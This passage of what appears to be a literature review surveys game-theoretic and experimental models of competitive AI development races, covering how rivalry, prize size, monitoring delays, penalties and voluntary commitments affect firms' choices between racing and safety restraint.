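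Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, every firm ends up with a product, and the risk to all of them depends on the least careful firm. Being more careful than that firm doesn't reduce the risk, so in equilibrium all firms choose the same safety level. With more rivals, a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe would harm each firm as much as before, so two can be the worst number of competing firms.

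This holds only if the prize is small enough. According to Polborn's equilibrium condition, a third rival reduces the pressure to cut safety if a firm would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, and increases it if the firm would gain more. With a prize worth a tenth of the loss, the pressure is about a third lower with five rivals than with two. With a prize worth ten times the loss, it is more than a quarter higher. An extra firm may also be more reckless than all the existing ones, and the most reckless firm determines how careful the others can be while staying competitive.

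The number of firms matters differently in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. If the industry's total risk at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, each added lab makes the others race harder. If each lab instead brings its own risk, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

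A merger between AI firms would therefore make the race safer in most of these models, though not in all of them.

### Racing for something that nobody should want

In the 2016 model, some team always builds the AI, so teams cannot prefer that nobody does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow the expected value of achieving AGI to be negative. They find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, this value is negative and the firms race anyway.

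For example, suppose that a firm gains 10 if it builds AGI first without a disaster, gains nothing if a rival does so, and loses 20 if either causes a disaster. If the risk of disaster is 40 percent, the firm's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 if it builds AGI first and −8 if a rival does. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather be first than second. Dziuda gives similar reasoning in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), noting that a firm that stays out of the race still suffers from a disaster.

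The model could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. But it shows only that this behaviour can be rational, and other motives would produce it too.

If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds, however, that when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all the labs together, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit it would get from a rule that binds everyone. If the prize were different, rivals might not slow down at all.

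### Money and computing power

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limiting each firm's resources always delays AGI, but the effect on the risk of disaster once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. With few firms, a limit can raise that risk because it leaves less room for safety work. Above the critical number of firms, a limit lowers the risk.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that when competitors are alike, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only if performance scales up faster than safety does.

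A large enough subsidy to a single firm can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. This fits the two-team case above, in which a firm with a big enough lead can be fully safe. But subsidizing a firm that is only slightly more productive or safety-conscious than its rivals can increase that risk, possibly because a modest subsidy turns a comfortable lead into a close race. A government that wanted to back the most careful developer would therefore need to know that this developer was much more careful than the others.

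### How decisive the prize is

The effects of information, the number of firms and resources depend on the assumptions. More consistently, races become more dangerous when the prize matters more or when skimping on safety wins it more reliably. Enmity and µ have this effect in the original model, and decisiveness usually has it in the version with luck. In Polborn's model, if a small advantage is decisive enough, every firm drops all restraint, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

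Gan tries to measure how much the contest for the prize contributes to the risk. In the model, three labs race through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 4 percent risk at the pace that is best for the labs jointly. The labs race partly because each wants the prize and partly because each bears only some of the risk it creates. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal, or 44 percent if the risk from racing is 25 percent instead of 75.

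The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would race at that speed. The model can therefore show what could make real labs race that fast, but not that they will.

Spending more on safety without slowing down helps much less in this model. If every lab raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk from racing would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. This result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that five times the computing power produces only about 1.6 times as much safety knowledge per month.

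If all labs published their research findings immediately, they would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, because none could get ahead. Publishing findings differs from public information in the 2016 model, where a follower learns how far behind it is but not how to catch up. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and Gan notes that it would also help foreign rivals.

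In all these models, firms can gain by moving first, and a disaster harms everyone. Rivalry can have the opposite effect when those assumptions fail, as it does among the competing buyers in Tsoy's model, who bear the losses from their own accidents. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) finds that competition can push firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their systems are technologically similar. It can also make them wait too long, because each firm wants to learn from its rivals' experiments before taking the risk itself.

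## Models of many firms that copy what succeeds

The firms in those models know the payoffs and work out their best choice. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less. Firms tend to copy others that are doing better, and the modeller calculates which strategies spread. In biology, a strategy spreads because animals that use it leave more offspring, but here it spreads by imitation.

Under the usual rule, a firm occasionally compares itself with another firm picked at random. If the other firm earns *d* more, the first copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where β measures how strongly firms respond to success. When β is 1, a firm copies a rival that earns 1 more about 73 percent of the time, and a rival with equal earnings 50 percent of the time. Firms also occasionally try a random strategy, so no strategy disappears permanently.

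### A prize that is close

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to 100 firms that meet in pairs to compete for a prize. In each round, a firm either restrains itself, which costs a little and moves it forward one step, or races, which costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps. The first firm to finish takes the prize, and firms that tie share it. A firm that always races has a probability *q* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

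Suppose the prize is so close that it far exceeds the revenue firms earn before reaching it. Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, so a firm that finishes *s* times as fast earns the prize at *s* times the rate. If the prize is worth 1 per round at the safe speed, then R = 1/2, T = (1 − *q*)*s*, S = 0 and P = (1 − *q*)*s*/2.

Both firms do better under mutual restraint if R > P, which simplifies to *q* > 1 − 1/*s*.

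In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a restrained firm earns an average payoff of (R + S)/2 and a racing firm earns (T + P)/2. In a large population, restraint takes over more easily than racing does if R + S > T + P. With the payoffs above, this condition becomes 1/2 > 3(1 − *q*)*s*/2, or *q* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Between these two levels of risk, racing spreads even though every firm would do better if all showed restraint. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and report that it runs from 0.33 to 0.78 when *s* is 1.5. The derivation ignores revenue and safety costs, but including them (4 and 1 per round, with no chance that anyone detects unsafe work) only moves the lower edge to 0.34.

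| Risk *q* | T | R | P | S | Game | Better for both | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | Deadlock | Racing | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | Assurance game | Restraint | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | Assurance game | Restraint | Restraint |

The dilemma zone therefore contains two different games. In the third row, a firm would do better to restrain itself if it were at least 82 percent sure that its rival would too, but imitators do not form such expectations. In an assurance game, R + S > T + P holds exactly when the trust threshold is below one half, so a population of imitators ends up acting like a firm that thinks its rival is as likely to restrain itself as not.

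Han and colleagues also include conditionally safe firms, which act safely in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. Including them does not shrink the zone when the prize is close. A conditionally safe firm that meets a racing one falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize as an unconditionally safe firm would.

More competitors widen the zone. Its upper edge rises from 0.78 to 0.94 when five firms compete at once instead of two, because a single racing firm can take the prize from all the restrained ones.

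### When a safety rule costs more than it gains

Inside the zone, a rule that requires every firm to show restraint leaves them all better off. At a risk of 0.5, it raises each firm's payoff from 0.38 to 0.50. At a risk of 0.9, it changes little, since restraint spreads without the rule. At a risk of 0.2, it lowers each firm's payoff from 0.60 to 0.50, because the speed the firms give up is worth more to them than the risk they avoid.

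A regulator would therefore have to know the risk before choosing the rule. Han and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then they can hardly control it.

If the prize is far off, revenue from each round matters more, and firms can take too little risk instead of too much. With the same revenue and safety cost and no detection, conditional restraint outcompetes racing once the risk passes 0.25, although the firms would earn more if they all raced at any risk below 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

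That conclusion is much too strong for AI. Social welfare in the model is the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out everyone else an unsafe product might hurt. The claim that racing can be best for all the firms also depends on counting payoffs per round. If firms cared about the size of the prize and not how soon they got it, mutual restraint would be better for them at almost any risk, and the dilemma zone would run from about zero to 0.67. An earlier prize is usually better, but a firm that values speed less than the model assumes has more to gain from a safety rule.

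Han and colleagues also try a version in which a disaster destroys the restrained rival's earnings too. The zone does not move, because a firm that has lost the contest has almost no earnings left to destroy. A catastrophe that harmed both firms beyond destroying their earnings would lower T, S and P together. Both edges of the zone would then move down, so safety rules would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

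### A shared danger with a threshold

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, study a public-goods game in which contributions count only if enough players make them. The players are AI researchers in groups such as laboratories, and each decides whether to make a personal sacrifice to follow an ethical guideline. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have.

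The same game can describe firms. Suppose five firms have 100 each, and restraint costs a firm 10. If at least three firms show restraint, there are no further losses. Otherwise, there is a 50 percent chance that every firm loses 80, which is an expected loss of 40 per firm.

| Other firms that restrain | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 50 | 60 |
| Exactly 2 | 90 | 60 |
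| 3 or 4 | 90 | 100 |

A firm that restrains gives up 10, and it avoids an expected loss of 40 only if its choice decides the outcome. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the chance of deciding the outcome is above one quarter. If each of the other four firms restrains with probability *x*, that chance is 6*x*²(1 − *x*)², which is above one quarter when *x* is between 0.29 and 0.71.

In a large population that forms such groups at random, restraint dies out if fewer than 29 percent of firms start with it. If more do, the population settles at 71 percent restrained firms, where both strategies earn the same. Even then, a group of five has too few restrained firms about one time in seven.

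Restraint is harder to sustain in larger groups. If 12 of 20 firms must restrain, the same proportion as in the group of five, the chance that one firm's choice decides whether enough do so never exceeds 18 percent, and restraint dies out whatever share of firms restrain at first. In the group of five, doubling the cost to 20 also makes restraint die out. LaCroix and Mohseni find both patterns throughout their model, and they recommend small groups, low costs and modest agreements that do not bundle many demands.

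The probability and size of the loss matter only through their product, so a 50 percent chance of losing 80 has the same effect as an 80 percent chance of losing 50. Players respond to the danger they perceive, and LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating it may do less harm than understating it. This advice is doubtful for anyone who will have to warn the same firms again, because firms that find one warning exaggerated may not believe the next.

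They also find that cooperation is more likely to succeed when a smaller share of the group has to cooperate. In the example, if all five firms had to show restraint, doing so would benefit a firm only if each were at least 71 percent likely to do it. Above that threshold, restraint would spread to every firm. Cooperation is therefore hardest to start in the worst case for AI safety, where one careless developer can cause a disaster for all, but once it takes hold, no firms free-ride.

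### Unequal firms

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) again models a contest for a prize, but one in which some firms have many more competitors than others. Each firm plays against its neighbours in a network and adds up its payoffs from all of them. Inequality here means differences in the number of connections, not in ability.

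On a grid, where every firm has four neighbours, the results hardly change. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, racing becomes less common and the dilemma zone shrinks, though it does not disappear. This is plausibly because a hub's neighbours copy it, so a hub that races does well only until they start racing too, while a hub that holds back earns more as they do the same.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some firms show restraint permanently, starting with the best connected. When the prize is close, a small minority of such firms sharply reduces racing among the rest. When the prize is far off, converting only the best-connected firm in a network of 1,000 is usually enough to make every firm show restraint.

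The benefit nearly vanishes when the model divides each firm's payoff by its number of competitors, so the result doesn't show that regulators need only deal with the biggest companies. The benefit depends on hubs earning more because they compete in more places, which makes them look successful to their neighbours. A large company that sells in many markets might have this influence over small ones, but the frontier developers all compete with one another, so their network looks more like the grid.

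### Penalties, rewards and commitments

Firms could also act on one another directly. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add restrained firms that slow down a racing rival, perhaps by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. Doing so also slows the restrained firms somewhat.

If the punishment is strong enough to bring both firms to a halt, the racing firm no longer gains from its rival's restraint. T drops to about zero, and R + S > T + P becomes R > P. Punishers then have the advantage over racing firms in the whole dilemma zone, even though the punishment hurts them as much as it hurts their rivals. Weaker punishment gives them this advantage in only part of the zone.

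When risk is low, a firm whose penalties slow its rival a lot and itself very little can overtake that rival and win, so restraint spreads even where all the firms would earn more by racing. Rewards avoid this problem. A firm that rewards restraint helps a restrained rival to speed up, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help adds 0.5 more to the rival's speed than it takes from the giver's, then with *s* at 1.5 rewarding firms can compete with racing ones once the risk reaches 0.67, instead of 0.78.

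Firms that give rewards always do worse than restrained firms that accept rewards and give none, so firms that give them stay rare. Penalties usually reduce racing more than rewards do. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when it is clearly high.

Voluntary commitments make it possible to penalise racing without knowing how risky it is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can agree before the contest not to race. The other firm or an outside institution can penalise a firm that signs and then races, but not one that refuses to sign.

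Signers restrain themselves only with other signers and race against everyone else. A signer therefore gets R with another signer and P with a refuser, while a refuser gets P with either. Leaving aside any cost of signing, firms do better by signing whenever R > P, which is true throughout the dilemma zone. At low risk, P is higher than R, so firms refuse to sign and are free to race.

These are conditional commitments, promises that a firm keeps only while its rivals keep comparable ones. The result is the strongest argument for them in this group of models. The weak point is cheating, because a firm that signs and then races gets T until the penalty takes effect. In the simulations, cheaters are rare when a punisher loses 0.3 of its speed and the cheater loses 1, but some survive when each loses 1. In the model, a firm can also see at once whether its partner has raced, which real firms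 often cannot do.

Each agreement is between two firms. If a single pact on the same terms covered five firms, one firm's refusal would set all five racing. Separate agreements between pairs would have the same problem, because a firm cannot train a model carefully to honor an agreement with one rival while training the same model carelessly to race another.

### How well imitation describes frontier developers

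The calculations for the dilemma zone assume a large population, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, give a condition that works for any number of players *N*. Restraint is the more common strategy if

R(*N* − 2) + S*N* > T*N* + P(*N* − 2).

*Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) confirms that this also holds for the copying rule used here. When *s* is 1.5 and five firms compete in pairs, the upper edge of the zone is 0.85 instead of 0.78. With only two firms, copying does not favour restraint at any risk short of certain disaster, because the racing firm always has the higher expected payoff.

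The same is true if all five compete in one contest. A restrained firm gets nothing as soon as anyone else races, so the racing firms always look more successful. This is a good reason to distrust the model for such a small group. In a two-firm contest with a risk of 0.9, racing against a restrained rival cuts a firm's own payoff from 0.50 to 0.15. A firm that thought ahead would see this, but an imitator sees only that the racing firm is doing better than its rival.

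Frontier developers do plan ahead, and they can talk to one another. People in a laboratory version of the contest also behaved less simply than the early models assume. To account for this, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds the strategy of racing first and then copying the rival, which earlier models often left out. When copying depends strongly on payoffs, firms that always race do best at low risk, those that race first and then copy do best at moderate risk, and conditionally safe firms do best at high risk. But the model matched the participants' choices best when β, the strength of that dependence, was only 0.01, which means that payoffs had little influence on what players copied.

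The contest models also give everything to the winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that several AI systems may coexist, and that users and institutions, which most of these models omit, could change what developers do. If a restrained firm that finished second kept part of the market, restraint would spread at lower levels of risk than in these models.

Catastrophe is the hardest thing to fit into these models, because learning by imitation needs some firms to fail while others watch. In LaCroix and Mohseni's game, a disaster strikes one group and the rest carry on, so players can see which groups did well. A disaster that ended the whole industry would leave nobody to learn from it. Until then, firms would only see racing succeed, and they would copy it however high the risk was. The models are more believable for ordinary failures, such as security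 breaches or bad advice to customers, which happen often and usually hit one firm at a time.

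## Models in which firms watch and answer each other

A frontier developer can watch its rivals' releases and change its own pace in response. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it may hold back today because its rivals would punish a sprint by racing too.

Firms can also respond to each other without considering past moves. Their strategies can depend only on the current state, such as how capable each firm is and how far safety work has progressed. Suppose a firm races when it is behind and holds steady when it is level. If its rival pulls ahead, the firm will race until it catches up and then hold steady again, no matter who started racing first. Economists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect.

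### When two firms would pace themselves

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in response to the September 2026 proposal to pace the frontier, which means limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A year of racing adds one unit to its capability. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises by *g* a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

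Until then, each unit of capability that a firm adds raises its profit by *a*, and each unit that its rival adds lowers that profit by *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

The simplest case has the same annual risk, *h*, at any distance above the threshold. If both firms pace along the threshold, their profits grow by *g*(*a* − *b*) a year and there is no risk. If both race, profits grow by *a* − *b* a year until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of *r*, each unit of current annual profit is worth

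R = 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) if both pace, and P = 1/(*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*)) if both race.

(The paper itself uses P for pacing and R for racing.) Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. If *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5, growth falls from 6 to 3 percent a year, so joint pacing is better once the risk passes 3 percent a year.

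That inequality compares the firms' payoffs when they move together, but it does not determine which equilibrium they reach. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half of its own 10 percent growth and still loses 4 percent a year to the rival's progress. Its growth falls from 6 to 1 percent, a loss of 5 percentage points, or (1 − *g*)*a*. A leader whose rival races no matter what will therefore slow down only if the risk is above 5 percent.

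With a discount rate of 10 percent, the formulas give these values.

| Annual risk | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 16.7 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 4% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Either |
| 6% | 14.3 | 10.0 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

At a risk of 4 percent, each firm is worth 14 percent more if both pace, yet both will race if each expects the other to race regardless. Slowing down first does not help against such a rival. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader on the threshold slows down until its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing, so the leader has to race too, and it ends up 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to deter the leader from slowing down.

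The strategy that sustains pacing does not require firms to punish each other. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and firms that are level at the threshold stay there. If one firm sprints ahead, its rival chases it, so it can keep its lead only by risking disaster indefinitely.

Firms that remember past moves could instead agree to pace until one of them stops pacing, and then race forever. With these profits, that threat does not make lasting pacing possible at any lower risk, because a firm that races always gets at least the joint-racing payoff. But memory also allows other deals. If *r* + *h* is less than *a*, the firms can sometimes do better than pacing by taking turns to push beyond the threshold, which puts everyone else in more danger.

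### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two boundaries fall from 3 and 5 percent to 1.2 and 2 percent. Higher risk also favours pacing. Patience matters only if the danger grows with distance from the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

Fiercer rivalry widens the range of risks over which the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If *b* doubles to 0.08, so that a rival's progress hurts a firm more, the lower boundary falls to 1 percent and the upper one stays at 5 percent. The firms have more to gain from slowing down together but no more reason to slow down alone.

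The 3 percent figure depends on the assumed parameter values, and AI profits may respond far more strongly to capability than those values imply. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the lower boundary would be an annual rate of 30 percent, or about one chance in four of disaster each year. The boundary can be that high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about losses to society would pace more readily.

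Firms can also let safety work fall so far behind that they will no longer pause for it. In the 4 percent case, level firms that are already above the threshold will pause if safety work can catch up within about two years. If it would take longer, they keep racing indefinitely, even under the strategy that sustains pacing. At a risk of 6 percent, the limit rises to almost five years.

A serious limitation of the model is that safety knowledge advances at the same speed, *g*, whatever the firms do. They choose how fast to go, but not how much to spend on safety. A firm that paid to raise *g* would make pacing easier for both, and its rival would benefit without paying, as in a public-goods game.

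### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, and rivals see a firm's progress only at deployment. A firm can then race unnoticed for the length of the lag. If *g* is 0.5, a one-year lag lets the firm build a lead equal to six months of racing. The lead is permanent if the rival responds by racing too.

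Between the two boundaries, pacing can therefore be sustained only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers, the longest lag that sustains it is about nine months at a risk of 3.1 percent, four years at 3.5 percent and nine years at 4 percent. Above 5 percent, pacing can be sustained at any lag, although joint racing is then also an equilibrium.

On these figures, a lag of a few months would matter only when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But if profits, risk and discounting all ran ten times as fast, nine years would shrink to 11 months, and secrecy would be a more practical worry.

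*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring in a model of two governments. If a violation is discovered late, the violator loses less from being caught, so deterrence requires more monitoring.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to the company. Their example is METR, which tests frontier models. Knowing a rival's capability often makes things worse in the 2016 race model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it lets firms respond to a rival's sprint before the rival benefits from it.

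The model probably understates the case for looking inside firms, because it assumes internal systems are harmless until deployment, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from experimental AI models.

### When a firm that stops cannot start again

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a version in which stopping is permanent and the danger lasts only while someone is still advancing. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk of going further outweighs what a firm would gain by advancing against a rival that had stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see it and have no reason to continue.

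Stopping is harder when news of a stop takes time to arrive and a rival may be the sort that never stops. If the unit of time in the paper's main example is read as a year, a race is more likely than not to end in disaster within a year. With an average delay of two and a half years, the payoffs are R = 10, T = 5, P = 1.18 and S = 0.74, where T is the payoff from racing on until news arrives that the rival has stopped.

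These payoffs make an assurance game with a trust threshold of only 8 percent, because racing is close to suicidal. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, T rises, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. The firms then need more trust to stop together. But stopping first also becomes safer, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
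|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 8% | 21% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |

When two firms are each 9 percent sure that the other is willing to stop, the outcome depends on the monitoring delay. With a delay of two and a half years, they can stop together on a date they both expect. With a delay of six months, a firm can benefit from stopping first. With a delay of one year, neither is possible, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Partial improvements in monitoring can therefore do harm. At these delays, the problem does not arise if each firm is at least 12 percent sure that the other is willing to stop.

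### Moving first for fear of being second

Two firms may also act when both would rather wait, because each fears the other will act first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players that can each deploy AGI. Tan mainly has states in mind, but the payoffs could also describe two firms.

Suppose AGI is worth 50 to the first player to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each player loses 200. The first player's expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. The second player's is −0.2 × 200 = −40. If nobody deployed, both would get 0. Yet a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy would rather go first and lose 10 than go second and lose 40.

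The expected cost of the disaster, 40, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying AGI is profitable only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If the disaster costs 400 instead of 200, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 112.5. Tan concludes that a worse disaster does not deter the race, and that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that made everyone more afraid, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules.

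This conclusion follows only if a player that waits is certain to be beaten. Suppose instead that the rival might wait too, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first. Then R = 0, T = −10, P = −25 and S = −40, which is an assurance game with a trust threshold of 60 percent. If the disaster costs 400, T falls to −50, P to −65 and S to −80, and the threshold falls to 23 percent. A worse disaster therefore makes it easier for both to wait, if each sees some chance that the other will.

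Tan discusses a model with a similar result, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it. But firms already in a race can still respond to each other, and Tan derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment.

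The remedies hold up better. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system does not cancel out. The penalty would have to be twice the disaster's cost to each player to delay deployment until it benefits the two players jointly. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral for a global catastrophe, although a smaller sum would still help. Sharing the prize also works. In the example with a disaster cost of 200, giving the runner-up 44 percent of AGI's value would have the same effect as the full penalty.

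Tan expects monitoring to ease the pressure to race early on, when a leader can see that nobody is close behind. Near the end it could add to that pressure, because a laggard that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. If each player also believes that it is the more careful one, it will think a disaster more likely if its rival goes first. The harm from a disaster then no longer cancels out of its decision and becomes another reason to go first.

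### Waiting until the technology is safer

Waiting is more attractive if it allows a player to learn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two rival states that can each see how much the other knows. In each period, a player can wait or deploy a more or less powerful version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A player that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely. A disaster reduces each player's payoff by 1, and losing reduces it by less. As in the 2016 model, the size of the reduction from losing measures enmity.

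When there is little enmity between the players, both may wait until the technology is safe. When there is more, the outcome depends largely on the player that is behind. It does not gamble if it has little chance of winning, but it deploys early if its cruder technology might work and it badly wants to win. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance at less risk. In the 2016 model, by contrast, where no team can wait to learn more, a close race is more dangerous.

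Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example with fairly low enmity, a player deploys the most powerful version it can, whether it is ahead or behind, if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is above 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both players hold off until the laggard catches up or one of them can deploy safely. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Reducing the risk further would help, because the players would be deploying anyway.

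In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress always favours restraint, because it allows firms that pace themselves to go faster. Both effects are plausible for AI firms, since better safety methods reduce the cost of careful development but could also lead a firm to release a model it would otherwise have kept back.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a trade between rivals in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, since each side loses something if it ends.

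### Why the models disagree

| Model | Who bears the disaster | Can a player resume after pausing? | What players see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Both lose all future profits | Yes | Each other's capabilities, at once or after a lag |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Both lose all future profits | No | Whether the other has stopped, at once or after a delay |
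| Tan | Both pay the same cost | The decision to deploy is final | Nothing that changes the thresholds |
| Stafford and colleagues | Both pay the same cost | A player that waits can deploy later | Each other's knowledge |

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the risk of a shared disaster gives a firm a reason to slow down, because doing so can change what its rival does and help prevent the disaster. In Tan's comparison, the same risk makes going first more attractive, because holding back only changes who causes the disaster. If the disaster hurt only the player that deployed, the second player in the example would get 0 instead of −40. Going first would then be better only above 62.5, and the suicide region would vanish. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold even when the harm is private, because players still cut corners to win.

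How long firms race also depends on whether the danger ends when they stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where advances already made leave a permanent risk of collapse. In that case, raising the risk by the same amount at every level of capability makes firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* cannot restart after they stop, which makes stopping a clear signal and guarantees that the race ends. If they could restart, the threat of resuming could lead them to stop earlier, but it could also prolong a race that would otherwise have ended. AI developers can restart a paused project whenever they like, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is the better guide to decisions about training. Tan's model fits a single deployment that settles the contest, but such a deployment may never happen if late entrants can keep catching up.

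In all four models, the players know how large the danger is, but real firms do not. A boundary of 3 percent is little help to two firms if one estimates the annual risk at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent.

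## Experiments with people and with language models

The models so far assume that firms work out their best reply or copy whoever is doing well. Laboratory experiments show how people choose when researchers pay them to play such games. Recently, researchers have also had language models play them.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, but could not talk to each other.

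The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

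Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict how often those people raced.

The data supported neither prediction. Participants raced about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, so a large effect would probably have shown up, though a small one might not.

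The researchers later added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which people raced 64 percent of the time. The increase is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions, which control for participants' backgrounds and allow for the influence of paired players on each other. The 10 percent and 60 percent treatments also ran months apart, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the first group but only 23 percent of the second.

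### What the players stood to gain

Each round is a deadlock on its own, but the race as a whole can be a different game. The table gives the expected payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold | How often people raced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 0.68 | 56% |
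| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 0.03 | 56% |

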